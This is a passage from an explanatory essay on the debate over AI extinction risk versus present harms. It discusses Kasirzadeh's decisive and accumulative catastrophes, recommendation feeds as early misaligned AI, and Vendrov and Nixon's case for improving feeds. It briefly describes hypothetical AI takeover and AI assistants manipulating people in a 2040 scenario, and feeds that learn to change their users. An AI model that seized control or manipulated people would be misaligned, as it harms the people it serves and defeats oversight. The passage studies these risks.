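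The method would at least show the main disagreement, which is often about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion will object to even one hearing on it, while almost no number will be enough for someone who puts it at one in ten. They are unlikely to agree on whether long-term risk distracts from present harms until they agree on how likely extinction is.

But some critics would refuse to fill in the table. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that choosing which risks to measure is political, and that some critics distrust the other side's motives. Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. The two camps might still cooperate on narrow measures that both want, such as algorithm audits.

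Other researchers argue that present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation by AI assistants and recommendation systems combines with cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that present harms could make other existential risks worse. For example, a population that has stopped trusting official information might respond badly to an engineered pandemic.

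If either argument is right, reducing manipulation also reduces existential risk, so the two causes compete less. However, Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and experiments on real feeds have mostly found small average effects on beliefs and hostility. Those experiments cannot test whether harms accumulate across a society over decades, but they give no reason to expect collapse.

People who accept the connection would still have to set priorities. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which helps with some present harms but, according to some theories of existential risk, would not reduce that risk.

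### Recommendation systems as an early case of misaligned AI

Russell argues that a feed can learn to change its users, a point Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote in a talk on the subject. His argument implies that recommendation systems are an early example of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want. In a post for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, Vendrov and Nixon used this idea to argue that improving recommendation systems was among the best causes to support.

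Vendrov and Nixon's main reason for improving recommendation systems was that the work might help with more advanced AI. In both cases, developers have to learn what people want from imperfect feedback, understand goals expressed in ordinary language and withstand deliberate manipulation. Recommendation systems have billions of users, so researchers can quickly find out whether a method works. A user might tell a feed that she wants to get fit, and researchers could ask her a month later whether its recommendations had helped. Vendrov and Nixon guessed, with very little confidence, that solving the problem for recommendation systems would solve 1% to 10% of the problem for advanced AI. They also estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full-time on the problem for recommendation systems.

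In 2021 they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms from recommendation systems was "quite weak and speculative". This weakens the case for treating feeds as an urgent problem, but not the case for using them to test methods.

They raised several objections themselves. Methods that work on a feed might fail on a much more capable system, and success with feeds could make people too confident about AI in general. A company that learns to reduce anger in a feed also learns how to increase it. Companies might also make these improvements on their own once doing so became profitable, in which case effective altruists could do more good elsewhere.

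The comparison with misaligned AI can also obscure who is responsible, which was one of Gebru and colleagues' complaints about the pause letter. When Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded even insulting comments, the software followed a rule the company had chosen. Better methods for learning what users want would help only if the company used them. If it earned more by ignoring them, the remedy would have to come from a regulator, a court or its customers.
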